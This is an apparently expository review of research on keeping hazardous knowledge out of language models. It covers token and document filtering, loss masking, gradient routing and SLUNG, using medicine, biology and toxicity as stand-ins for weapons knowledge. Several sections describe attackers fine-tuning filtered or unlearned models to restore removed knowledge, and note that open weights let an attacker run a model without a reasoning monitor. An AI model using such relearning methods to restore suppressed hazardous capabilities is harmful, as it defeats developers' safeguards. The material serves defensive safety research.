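Training makes this worse. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. At each training position, gradient descent raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others, each in proportion to the probability the model gave it. If the filter flags "angioplasty" wherever it occurs, tokens found only in that word are never correct at a position that counts toward the loss, so training only lowers their scores. Even if the model had a fair idea from context of what an angioplasty is, it would still give the word a very low probability.

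Token removal benefits from the same effect and from a second one. The flagged tokens were also missing from its models' training input, so much of the context in an ordinary medical test paragraph is unfamiliar, and the models' loss would be high even on the harmless words. Document removal benefits less from this second effect because so many medical words remain in the documents it keeps. Part of the gap between slowdowns of 30 and 7,000 may therefore reflect the models' familiarity with medical vocabulary rather than their medical knowledge.

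A multiple-choice question is a better check because the model answers with a letter. No filter masked the letters A to D, so a model that had learned medicine by reading about it could show that knowledge without writing any medical words.

### Exam questions

Rathi and Radford first taught their largest models to answer in this format, using about 122,000 questions on reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and school science. Accuracy on held-out questions of the same sort rose from 23% to 66%, so confusion about the format can't explain a low score on medicine.

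Rathi and Radford then tested the models on MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, two large sets of medical exam questions, and on the medical subjects in MMLU. Models trained on filtered text scored near chance on the first two sets, whichever filtering method they used. Token filtering lowered scores more than document removal did on MedQA-USMLE and on MMLU's medical subjects. This supports the ranking by loss, although the differences on these tests are far smaller than a factor of 200.

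Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on the other non-medical subjects in MMLU. The models with token filtering did as well as the one with document removal on all the subjects to be preserved. Some of the drop in biology probably occurred because human physiology was classed as medical, and biology exams cover it too.

Rathi and Radford also gave the models a cloze test before training them on multiple-choice questions, and the results were much the same. A cloze test brings back some of the bias in favour of masking, since the model has to score medical phrases, but the bias is weaker than in the plain loss because the wrong options are usually medical phrases too.

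It is easier to get near-chance scores from a small model than from a large one. A model of 1.8 billion parameters does poorly on medical exams even when trained on all the medical text on the web, so the filter had only a modest amount of exam knowledge to prevent. This is one reason to look at easier questions.

### Questions from the public

HealthSearchQA is a set of health questions of the kind people type into a search engine. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to hold a conversation, asked them these questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge separately whether each answer was factually correct, at all relevant to the question, and in fluent English. A true answer could count as correct even if it didn't address the question.

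Token filtering reduced the correctness, relevance and fluency of answers the most, though the paper's text and chart caption disagree on by how much. According to the caption, correct answers became up to 20 times less common than with the unfiltered model, and relevant or fluent ones about three times less common. Document removal also made the answers worse, but by less. On 3,000 general requests from another collection, Alpaca, all the models performed about equally well, with a very slight decline after filtering. That comparison used a single training run for each method.

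Rathi and Radford print the models' answers to five randomly chosen questions. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly described food contaminated with a bacterium. The model trained with document removal still linked botulism to food, but included toxins from fungi among the causes. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model trained with token removal described botulism as the formation of a new or larger cell, and continued describing cell division until it reached the length limit.

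These examples fit the statistics on scattered words. A model can learn that botulism comes from food by reading a warning about home canning on a recipe site. A document filter would have little reason to remove that page, but a token filter would catch the sentence.

One drawback is that the filtered models rarely gave answers like "I don't know." When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all of them interpreted "cold" at least partly as temperature and gave thresholds in degrees. A confident wrong answer to a weapons-related question may be harmless or even welcome, but in a domain where ordinary users also ask questions, a developer would need to train the model to decline to answer.

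### Training the medicine back in

To test relearning, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until its loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's. For each model, they chose the learning rate that required the fewest steps, as an attacker would. For comparison, they applied RMU to an ordinary model, with PubMed papers as the text to forget and old books from Project Gutenberg as the text to preserve.

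At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with RMU was the easiest to restore. An attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens of medical text to restore the model with document removal, 3 times as many with loss masking, and 13 times as many with token removal. Loss masking therefore took twice as much text to undo as document removal, and token removal almost nine times as much.

RMU did badly despite a far better starting position. Its loss on medical text before the attack was 10.73, three times that of token removal. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, a model guessing at random would have a loss of about 11.5, so RMU had left the model with almost no ability to predict medical text. Most of that effect vanished within a couple of fine-tuning steps, whereas the filtered models improved gradually, as expected of models learning something new. RMU also got worse with scale. Larger models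 of every kind needed less fine-tuning as a proportion of their original training, but that proportion fell fastest after RMU.

Relearning took more than four times as much training after token removal, which hides the flagged tokens from the model, as after loss masking. The most likely reason is that the loss-masked models had learned something about medicine, or at least its vocabulary, from reading those tokens. This experiment can't distinguish between the two.

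Document removal looks much weaker here than in the work of O'Brien and colleagues, but the studies are hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a narrower subject more strictly and measured recovery with exam questions. Rathi and Radford's document filter left medical words in more than half of the original documents, so the model trained on the filtered data began the attack fairly close to the target loss.

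The target is also lenient, because an attacker could match the unfiltered model's loss without recovering its knowledge. A model can lower its loss on PubMed papers a good deal by adapting to their vocabulary and style, without learning which drug treats which disease.

These multiples apply to an attacker who trains the model on text full of medicine, whereas the slowdown of 7,000 describes how slowly a model learns medicine from text that contains hardly any. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) reran token removal at about one billion parameters. The model needed 0.23 million tokens of medical text, roughly the length of two novels, to reach the unfiltered model's loss, compared with 0.10 million after document removal. Token removal's advantage was therefore about twofold, compared with almost ninefold in Rathi and Radford's experiment, which used a larger model, a different training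 algorithm and a different document filter.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that has never learned about a dangerous subject might be bad at recognising it, and so bad at refusing to discuss it. Several earlier studies supported this worry by finding that models trained on more toxic text are better at identifying toxicity and easier to steer away from it.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests from Alpaca. They then tried the models on new questions from both collections, and repeated the whole procedure three times with different random seeds.

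The model with token removal learned best to distinguish health questions from ordinary requests. It refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one and didn't refuse ordinary requests. The model with document removal did worst, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

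This last result depends on how the model has to refuse. In a second version, Rathi and Radford had the models refuse by outputting a single special token instead of a sentence. Token removal was again clearly ahead of the unfiltered model, and loss masking was about level with it. Document removal was now only slightly behind and led to few refusals of ordinary requests. The advantage of token removal therefore looks solid, but the excessive refusals after document removal may come more from having to generate a sentence than from difficulty recognising medicine.

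Rathi and Radford argue that a model can refuse medical questions without understanding medicine, because it only needs to distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. This also accounts for the conflict with the work on toxicity. Toxic text consists mostly of ordinary words, which are common in every model's training data, so a model has to understand how they are used to recognize toxicity. A model that has never received the word "thrombus", however, can recognize it as unfamiliar from the word alone.

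They checked the idea with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. Probes could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as the models grew. On the harder task of telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers, probes on small models with token filtering did substantially worse than probes on the unfiltered model or the one with document removal. This would be expected if the small token-filtered models represent all medical text as equally unfamiliar.

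If questions about infectious disease and neurology both covered filtered material, a developer therefore couldn't easily train such a model to refuse the former while still answering the latter. The explanation also suggests that a model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar may refuse harmless questions about a rare language or a newly discovered particle. Rathi and Radford didn't test for this, and Alpaca would seldom reveal such refusals because it consists of general requests.

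Refusals add little protection to an open-weight model, but when a company controls access to the model, they provide some defence against a user who puts a hazardous document in the prompt. Rathi and Radford argue that safeguards during and after pretraining can reinforce each other in this way.

### From medicine to weapons

The experiment's main weakness is that it uses medicine, which nobody is trying to keep out of language models, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Medicine is a broad subject with its own large vocabulary and is common on the web, whereas the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is rare and shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary microbiology. A token filter might do better on weapons knowledge because there is less to catch, or worse because a hazardous sentence can consist entirely of words that the developer wants the model to know. In that case, detecting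 whether the model has seen a word would not help it refuse hazardous requests either.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this kind of filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where the same facts have harmless and harmful uses. They suggest that a company could give the public a filtered model and give trusted users a fully capable one. Because most of the benefit of filtering comes from early in training, they expect that a developer could add the missing material later at reasonable cost, instead of training a second model from scratch, though they think an attacker would still find it expensive. Both expectations can hold only if the developer has something the attacker lacks, such as the hazardous text itself or far more computing power. The developer has little such advantage in medicine, where the text is public and a small amount of it brings the loss back down.

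Scale is the other large uncertainty. The trend favours filtering up to 1.8 billion parameters, but Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a capable enough model might work out a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a handful that it finds with a search tool. Frontier models are far larger than the 7-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, and Rathi and Radford call for experiments beyond that size.

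They think filtering would remain useful even after such a reversal. A model that lacks the knowledge would need long reasoning to work it out, and that reasoning would give a monitor much more evidence than the user's question alone. This is plausible for a company that runs the model on its own servers and can read the reasoning. It doesn't help with open weights, because an attacker can run the model without a monitor.

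Another limit is that Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to find tokens related to medical knowledge. A developer wants to remove whatever makes the model more capable, which is not always the same text. A page on how to plan a controlled experiment contains no hazardous facts but may still help a model design a dangerous one. A list of disease names is medical but teaches a model almost nothing. Rathi and Radford suggest selecting text directly by its influence on the unwanted capability, using methods that estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a model's behaviour.

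*Bergson* (2026), a paper on open-source software for such estimates, includes a small trial on biosecurity. The researchers fine-tuned the strongly filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the WMDP collection of hazardous papers. They then estimated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on the stricter set of WMDP biology questions. Filtering out tokens according to these estimates raised the loss on the questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random filtering. The estimates clearly identify tokens that matter, although the increase is small. The comparison with random filtering also doesn't show whether the estimates work better than a classifier that looks for hazardous knowledge, which would need much less compute to run over a whole pretraining corpus.

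## When the labels are wrong or incomplete

Every filter depends on a classifier, and classifiers err in both directions: they miss some hazardous text and flag some harmless text.

Two numbers describe these errors. Recall is the share of the hazardous items that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of the flagged items that really are hazardous. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

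F1 is close to 1 only if precision and recall both are. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues has a recall of 98%, but its precision of 44% brings its F1 down to 0.61.

F1 suits a developer who considers missing a hazardous document as bad as removing a harmless one, but developers of safety filters often don't. Glarou and Jaggi set their medical document filter to remove a fifth of all tokens, and it caught 99% of the medical documents at a precision of 45%. The threshold with the highest F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data.

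Precision also depends on how common the hazardous text is. A classifier that catches 90% of hazardous tokens and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has 90% precision if half of all tokens are hazardous. If one token in a hundred is hazardous, it flags 11 harmless tokens for every hazardous one it catches, and its precision is 8%. Rathi and Radford trained their classifiers on samples that were half medical. Text about weapons is far rarer, so the classifiers' scores probably wouldn't hold for it.

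### Finding the medical tokens

A language model can easily judge what a page is about, but Rathi and Radford needed a label for every token. They took these labels from the internal activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector from a long list of features, of which only a few may be active at any one token. Because so few are active at once, a feature often responds to something recognisable, such as references to health. The autoencoder they used has about 16,000 features. Their labelling had three steps:

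1. Claude 3.5 Haiku described what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged from the description whether the feature was medical. Rathi and Radford dropped features whose descriptions did badly in an automatic check, which left 600.
2. A token counts as medical if at least two of the 600 features are strongly active on it, meaning at least four standard deviations above their average.
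3. A token next to a medical one also counts as medical if at least one of the 600 features is active on it at all. The rule then applies to the neighbours of the new token, and so on until no more tokens qualify.

The second step requires two features because one is unreliable. Some feature descriptions are poor, and a broad health feature can also respond to plain biochemistry. The third step extends the labels from keywords to the surrounding passages. In "insert the catheter", only the last word is obviously medical, but Rathi and Radford wanted to label the whole phrase. They chose the cutoffs mostly by looking at the results, and the labels still contain errors.

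Running a nine-billion-parameter model over the whole training corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier needs context from both sides of a token, because whether "virus" belongs to medicine or computer security may depend on the words after it. An ordinary language model reads only the words before. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, joined their activations at each token, and fitted a linear probe to the result.

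The final version, listed at 224 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.894 on web pages from the pretraining collection. ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for their document filter, has 395 million parameters and reached 0.812 with the same kind of probe. A much smaller version of the two-direction model reached 0.880, so most of the gain came from the two-direction design and pretraining on educational web pages. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, some of which are wrong, so a classifier that identified medical content perfectly would score below 1.

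### A lower score but a better filter

For document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained a probe on the same bidirectional model, but used Claude Sonnet 4's judgements of whole documents as labels. The token classifier made the better filter, even though its F1 was 0.894 and the document probe's was 0.941.

One score counts documents and the other counts tokens. The document score treats a flagged document as correct if it is medical overall, however much harmless text it contains. Counted in tokens, the document filter's precision is 50%, so even with perfect recall its F1 could not exceed 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, and its actual recall was lower.

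More accurate token classifiers tend to make better filters. Rathi and Radford set each version of their classifier to flag exactly 20% of tokens, then trained models on the filtered text. The more accurate versions generally gave a better combination of high medical loss and low loss on everything else.

### Errors added on purpose

To find out how much labelling errors matter, Rathi and Radford took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped a random share of them, from medical to non-medical and the reverse. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters with the corrupted labels. Even the classifier behind the 7,000-fold slowdown disagreed with the autoencoder on 11% of tokens, so the flips came on top of existing errors. If the classifier has accuracy a and each label flips with probability r, the new error rate is

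1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

When *a* is 0.89, flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and each further increase mattered less.

Random flips differ from the mistakes a real classifier makes. If 5% of the labels are flipped at random, the model trains on about 5% of the occurrences of every medical word, so it learns a little about everything. A real classifier is more likely to miss the same things each time, such as the slang name of a drug. The model would then not learn most of medicine, but it could learn one topic in full, and for weapons knowledge one topic might be enough to be dangerous. With noise targets, a missed token also trains the model to predict the true word, which the flagged tokens train it not to predict.

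The simplest remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold, which trades precision for recall. Rathi and Radford tried this with loss masking and found that stricter filters brought models closer to the ideal of high loss on medical text and low loss elsewhere, provided the models were large enough. They explain that a strict filter removes nearly all of the medical text but leaves some of the harmless text, and a large model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. Stricter filters also lower general performance at a given model size, so compensating for a poor classifier this way takes more compute and requires text to spare.

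### Labels from a coarser or weaker source

A model small enough to label text with little compute may have no features for the finer points of weapons research, and without them the autoencoder method wouldn't work. Rathi and Radford tested a cruder substitute, in which Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents and every token took the label of its sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these labels agreed with the autoencoder's labels only slightly less often. They were also slightly worse as filters, and the gap grew with the size of the model trained on the filtered text.

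This is useful for anyone filtering a real hazard, because a capable language model can judge sentences using only a written definition. The method works because labeling errors tend to cancel out. A word like "the" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, so the classifier learns that the word is weak evidence of the topic, however it is labeled in any one document.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a classifier can outperform the weaker one that labeled its training data. They trained weak classifiers on top of a 13-million-parameter model, used them to label new data, and trained the 224-million-parameter classifier on those labels. The larger classifier did better than the weak one at classifying tokens but consistently worse at classifying documents. This may be because a document classifier has far fewer examples to learn from, so errors in the labels are less likely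 to average out.

Even the weak classifiers learned from labels produced by models far more capable than the ones Rathi and Radford were training. A company building its most capable model yet has no stronger model to label the data. It is an open question how much computing power the company would need to produce good labels.

### Using surprise to find tokens

Private information poses a similar problem, since a password can sit in the middle of useful code. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, a study from OpenAI, look for such text without a classifier. They run a publicly available language model over the training data and measure how improbable it finds each short run of tokens:

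surprise = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | everything before it)

Here n is the number of tokens in the run, usually four. Loss masking applies to the runs above a threshold. A password is random, so the public model can't predict it, while most of the surrounding code is routine.

Tyagi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on coding conversations that contained 100 invented private values, each repeated in 100 conversations. An attacker who had roughly the first three-quarters of a value and could sample 128 continuations recovered a close match for 66.3% of the values. With surprise masking, this share fell to 2.3%, and the model still learned to use the coding library. Masking the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on recovery, and the same was true of using a trained detector of personal information.

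The method did much worse on personal information in ordinary text. On a collection covering 82 types of personal information, surprise had an F1 of about 0.28, compared with 0.785 for a detector trained for the task. On real-looking credentials in code, surprise ranked a credential character above an ordinary one 90% of the time. But because credentials are rare, even the best single threshold caught too much ordinary code, and its F1 was only 0.47.

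How badly a model predicts a text is a poor guide to whether the text contains hazardous knowledge. Tyagi and colleagues distinguish private content, which the public model was never trained on, from sensitive content, which it may predict well. Published virology is sensitive but not private, so a good public model will predict much of it easily. A model that had never been trained on virology would predict it badly, but it would also do badly on other science missing from its training data.

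### Putting hazardous knowledge where it can be deleted

Gradient routing is a different way to handle missing labels. It leaves the hazardous text in the training data but directs what the model learns from the flagged part into a small set of reserved weights, which the developer deletes after training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget domain was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, a fifth of the total. When all of these stories were labelled, removing them was the most robust method. When any were left unlabelled and treated as harmless, gradient routing did better than removing the labelled ones, though it also made the model worse at stories outside the forget domain.

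Cloud and colleagues attribute the result to what they call absorption. Training on labelled hazardous text makes the reserved weights good at predicting such text. Those weights are also active when the model processes unlabelled hazardous text, so they help predict that too. This reduces the prediction error, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

They also tried a 700-million-parameter model, for which they labelled just 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "RNA" and "pathogens". Deleting the reserved weights badly damaged the model, raising the loss by 1.9 on ordinary web text and by 1.7 on hazardous biology papers. After a short repair on web text and some retraining on two hazardous examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the hazardous papers, but only 0.03 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 labelled tokens out of the measurement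 made little difference, so the reserved weights had absorbed more than those words. However, an increase of 0.18 is modest, and the attack used only two examples.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. Language models are usually transformers, which consist of a series of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and hidden units, which process each position separately. In every block, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 hidden units for the forget domain. They then divided the training data into three groups and treated each differently.

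| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | On | Reserved only |
| Labelled harmless | Off | All the others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

Turning off the reserved weights for some harmless text trains the model to work without them, so deleting them later does less damage. The original method blocked learning signals partway through the network, which disturbed the training of other weights and still let some hazardous updates through. Selective Gradient Masking computes all the updates as usual, then discards those from hazardous text that would change weights outside the reserved set.

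In their first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They knew the language of every story, so they could choose exactly how many labels to hide. For comparison, they trained other models without the labelled Spanish stories. Before measuring each trained model's loss, they adjusted its overall preference for particular tokens, so that a model that had only stopped producing Spanish words would not be mistaken for one that lacked knowledge of Spanish. Rathi and Radford did not make this correction when they measured slowdowns.

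Filtering lost its advantage in removing Spanish once a few Spanish stories got through. With 1% of them unlabelled, Selective Gradient Masking ended with almost the same Spanish loss as a perfect filter, and a much higher one than a filter that missed the same 1%. Its English was somewhat worse than the filtered model's, about as good as that model's had been after 80% of its training. In a wider test that included false alarms as well as misses, gradient masking removed more Spanish than filtering at nearly every setting where some Spanish was missed. It did worse on English at most settings, and the difference was largest when the labels were good.

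Shilov and colleagues measured how much the rest of the network learned from unlabelled text by working out how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. In one run, the rest of the network learned as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. They call this ratio leakage, and here it was 0.7%. (It is unrelated to context leakage, which comes from reading flagged tokens.) A filter has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

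Spanish is about the easiest forget domain because it has its own vocabulary and grammar, so a few labelled stories are enough to train the reserved weights to respond to it. A hazardous paragraph in a microbiology paper has much more in common with the text around it.

### Biology on Wikipedia

The second test is closer to a real case. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using the topic labels that Wikipedia's classifier assigns to articles. Articles labeled biology contained 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers added no labeling errors, but an article on medicine or farming can contain a lot of biology without being labeled biology. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removes biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removes articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

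The results are reported as a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on the other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | About 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | About 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

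A compute penalty of 95% is a 20-fold slowdown, and 99% is a 100-fold slowdown. The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they trained for the same number of steps, with more general articles replacing the ones removed. The 5% for gradient masking, which appears as 6% elsewhere in the paper, is the share of compute lost by using the method.

Gradient masking clearly beats the strict filter, since it removes more biology knowledge and does less damage to the neighbouring subjects. Compared with the weak filter, it increases the slowdown in biology from 20-fold to 100-fold, but it also increases the loss in medicine, chemistry and the environment from 7% to 38%. Shilov and colleagues argue that gradient masking still has the better tradeoff, because its biology loss is higher at any given loss on the neighbouring subjects.

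Gradient masking resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology until its performance matched the unfiltered model's. This took 13 million biology tokens after RMU, 85 million after the weak filter, and 92 million after either the strict filter or gradient masking. Those 92 million tokens are about two-thirds of all the biology in the original corpus, so the attacker had to teach the subject almost from the beginning.

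Some of the removal may still have been shallow. Shilov and colleagues compared their model with filtered models that were equally good at general knowledge. Their model's biology loss at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, then followed the same path. The models were also too small for tests such as WMDP, so all of these results are based on loss.

### A removable module for each subject

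Before its reserved weights are deleted, a model trained with gradient masking should in principle contain knowledge of the hazardous subject, and a developer could offer that version to trusted users. In the Wikipedia test, however, the model contained little knowledge of biology even before deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. Looser settings reduced that penalty to 30%, but they also reduced the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

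*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, a method that adds a small extra network to each block of the model for every hazardous subject. Text on virology, for example, passes through both the main network and the virology module. It always updates the module, but in the main experiments it updates the main network only about half of the time. With harmless text, a random module is sometimes switched on, so that the main network works with or without one. The developer can then turn each module on or off separately in the finished model.

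The hazardous subjects were virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, with the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for specialised code. Each made up 0.25% of the training text, which is more realistic than a forget domain that makes up half or a fifth of the text. When all the labels were present, an 800-million-parameter model with GRAM came close to separately filtered models, both on the subjects kept and on those removed. GRAM needed one training run to produce five combinations of subjects, while filtering needed five. A simpler method, which trains on filtered text first and then adds a small set of weights for each subject, did about as well overall but less well when several sets were switched on together.

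Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the filtered model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered one on the removed subjects, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Rathi and Radford had found the same trend up to 1.8 billion parameters, with different subjects and a different measure. The evidence is weaker at 2 and 5 billion parameters, where each method was run only once. At 5 billion, GRAM was also unexpectedly good at virology when its module was on, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined updates from small batches.

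GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, and much better than an unlearning method. But the tests used only about half a million tokens per subject, and an attacker could easily use more.

Roland and colleagues tested missing labels by hiding half of them when training 400-million-parameter models. The filter treated unlabelled text as harmless, while GRAM let it update every part of the model. To measure removal, they found the point in an ordinary model's training at which it reached the same loss on the removed subjects. That point was 85% of the way through training for filtering and 60% for GRAM, so GRAM removed more. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 96% against 99% for filtering.

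Matching 60% of ordinary training is good evidence that GRAM handles missing labels better than filtering does, but it doesn't show how much virology the model still knows. Much of the loss on a virology paper depends on general English and scientific style, which the model learns elsewhere, so the measure makes removal look weaker than it is. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, the figure was 78% even after filtering with perfect labels.

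Roland and colleagues hid labels at random, as Shilov and colleagues did with Spanish, so the reserved weights still had labelled examples of every kind of hazardous text to learn from. A real classifier would tend to miss the unusual cases, and absorption may work less well when the unlabelled text looks unlike the labelled text. The Wikipedia test and the 20 virology words are closer to that situation, and their results were less dramatic.

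Anthropic, which employs two of the researchers, has not applied GRAM to any Claude model or tested it in a production training pipeline. It also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate the two.

None of these studies compared gradient routing with a token filter. Cloud and colleagues removed whole stories, Shilov and colleagues removed whole stories or articles, and Roland and colleagues sorted text by the dataset it came from. This hardly matters for Spanish stories, because every token in them belongs to the forget domain. It could matter a lot for Wikipedia, where a token filter might filter out the biology in a medical article and keep the rest. Gradient masking did this better than either article filter. A token filter would not help with labels missing at random, since the model would still learn from every hazardous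 token the filter missed.

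## What a model learns from masked text it can still read

Context leakage is what a model learns from reading masked tokens that it isn't trained to predict. Some developers want this learning. For example, a model that moderates online comments has to recognise insults without producing them. But context leakage makes masking less effective for a developer who wants to keep knowledge of pathogens out of a model.

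### The path through later words

If a text begins "Thrombin makes blood clot", each word is one token, and a filter flags only "Thrombin", the model still trains on three predictions under loss masking: "makes" from "Thrombin", "blood" from "Thrombin makes", and "clot" from "Thrombin makes blood".

Before doing anything else with a token, a language model looks up a vector for it, called an embedding, whose numbers are weights that training can change. If e is the embedding of "Thrombin", training adjusts it according to

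∂L/∂e = w₂ · ∂ℓ₂/∂e + w₃ · ∂ℓ₃/∂e + w₄ · ∂ℓ₄/∂e

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th word, wᵢ is that word's weight in the total, and ∂ℓᵢ/∂e is how fast that loss changes as e changes. The first word has no term of its own, with or without masking, because the model predicts each word before reading it. Loss masking sets w₁ to zero, and w₁ isn't in the formula. Masking a single word therefore removes nothing of what the model learns from reading it. (Some models use one set of vectors both for reading words and for scoring predictions. Masking does then affect e, but only through the scoring.)

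Training lowers the loss on "clot" by changing e and the attention weights that carry information forward from "Thrombin", until the model predicts clotting after that word. The model isn't trained to complete "The enzyme that makes blood clot is", because the answer is the masked word. It might still do well on a multiple-choice question about thrombin, where the word is given.

The model learns less from flagged text when the flagged passages are longer. If the filter had flagged the whole sentence, the loss on "clot" would be masked too, and the model could learn from "Thrombin" only by predicting unflagged text that came later. Rathi and Radford's labelling rule, which extends the flag from a medical keyword to the words around it, therefore has the second benefit of removing the nearby targets, which usually depend most on the keyword.

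### Reading insults without writing them

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, use this path on purpose. Their method, Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG), keeps risky tokens in the context and trains on all the other tokens as usual. For the risky tokens it offers two losses, where p is the probability that the model gives the true token:

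- **Masked:** 0
- **Unlikelihood:** −log(1 − p)

The masked version is ordinary loss masking. The unlikelihood loss rises with p, the probability the model assigns to the risky token, from 0.01 when p is 1% to 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 90%. Its gradient with respect to the token's logit equals p, so it has little effect on tokens that are already improbable. It also doesn't specify a replacement, so the lost probability goes to the other tokens in proportion to what they already had.

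Wang and colleagues tested both versions on toxic language. They took a late checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open model whose makers had filtered toxic text out of its training data. They then finished the training run on its last four billion tokens, after replacing about 5% of them with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. A classifier scored these documents sentence by sentence, rating 34 million tokens as definitely toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 97 million as harmless. The masked version applied no loss to either toxic group. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalising the possibly toxic ones as well made the model slightly worse. A false alarm does more harm with the unlikelihood loss, since it trains the model not to predict an ordinary word.

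The researchers measured generation by having each model continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the continuations for toxicity. They measured understanding by training linear probes on each model's final-layer activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. A model trained normally on all the Reddit text produced the most toxic continuations by a significant margin. Both SLUNG models produced less toxic text, and probes on them recognised toxic comments better than probes on the normally trained model. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the gain must have come from reading the toxic ones. The SLUNG models kept their advantage after the researchers trained all the models to follow instructions.

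In shorter runs with 20 million to 320 million toxic tokens, models trained with masking recognized toxicity better when they saw more toxic text, but they also wrote somewhat more toxic continuations. This increase in toxicity was much smaller than with normal training. The unlikelihood loss made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 17.9 against 17.1 for masking. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general, and they recommend masking where that matters.

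### Facts about people the model doesn't name

Wang and colleagues' other experiment is a proof of concept for copyrighted text, which a developer may want a model to know about but not reproduce. They used no copyrighted material. Instead, they fine-tuned OLMo 1B on only the answers from TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They treated the authors' names as risky tokens and everything else as safe. They then asked the model the questions and had GPT-4o mark the replies.

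| Training | Replies containing a name | Fully correct | Some correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Normal fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model's high figure in the first column comes from copying names out of the questions. The models trained with SLUNG seldom copied names. When asked what a novelist is best known for, they began with "She" instead of her name. The masked model did this even though its training didn't penalize names, probably for the same reason that masked medical words became so improbable in Rathi and Radford's models.

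Masking the names reduced the number of fully correct answers by about a quarter. The remaining correct answers show that the model had still learned facts about people whose names it was never trained to predict. When it read a name in a question, it could give the profession or book titles that had followed that name in training.

Wang and colleagues therefore use "understanding" for two different abilities. In the toxicity experiment it means recognition, since a probe only has to sort comments into two groups. A developer worried about weapons would welcome that ability, because a model that recognises a dangerous request can refuse it. In the experiment on authors it means knowing facts, which the developer wants to prevent when the facts are dangerous. Loss masking has no setting that allows recognition while blocking factual knowledge.

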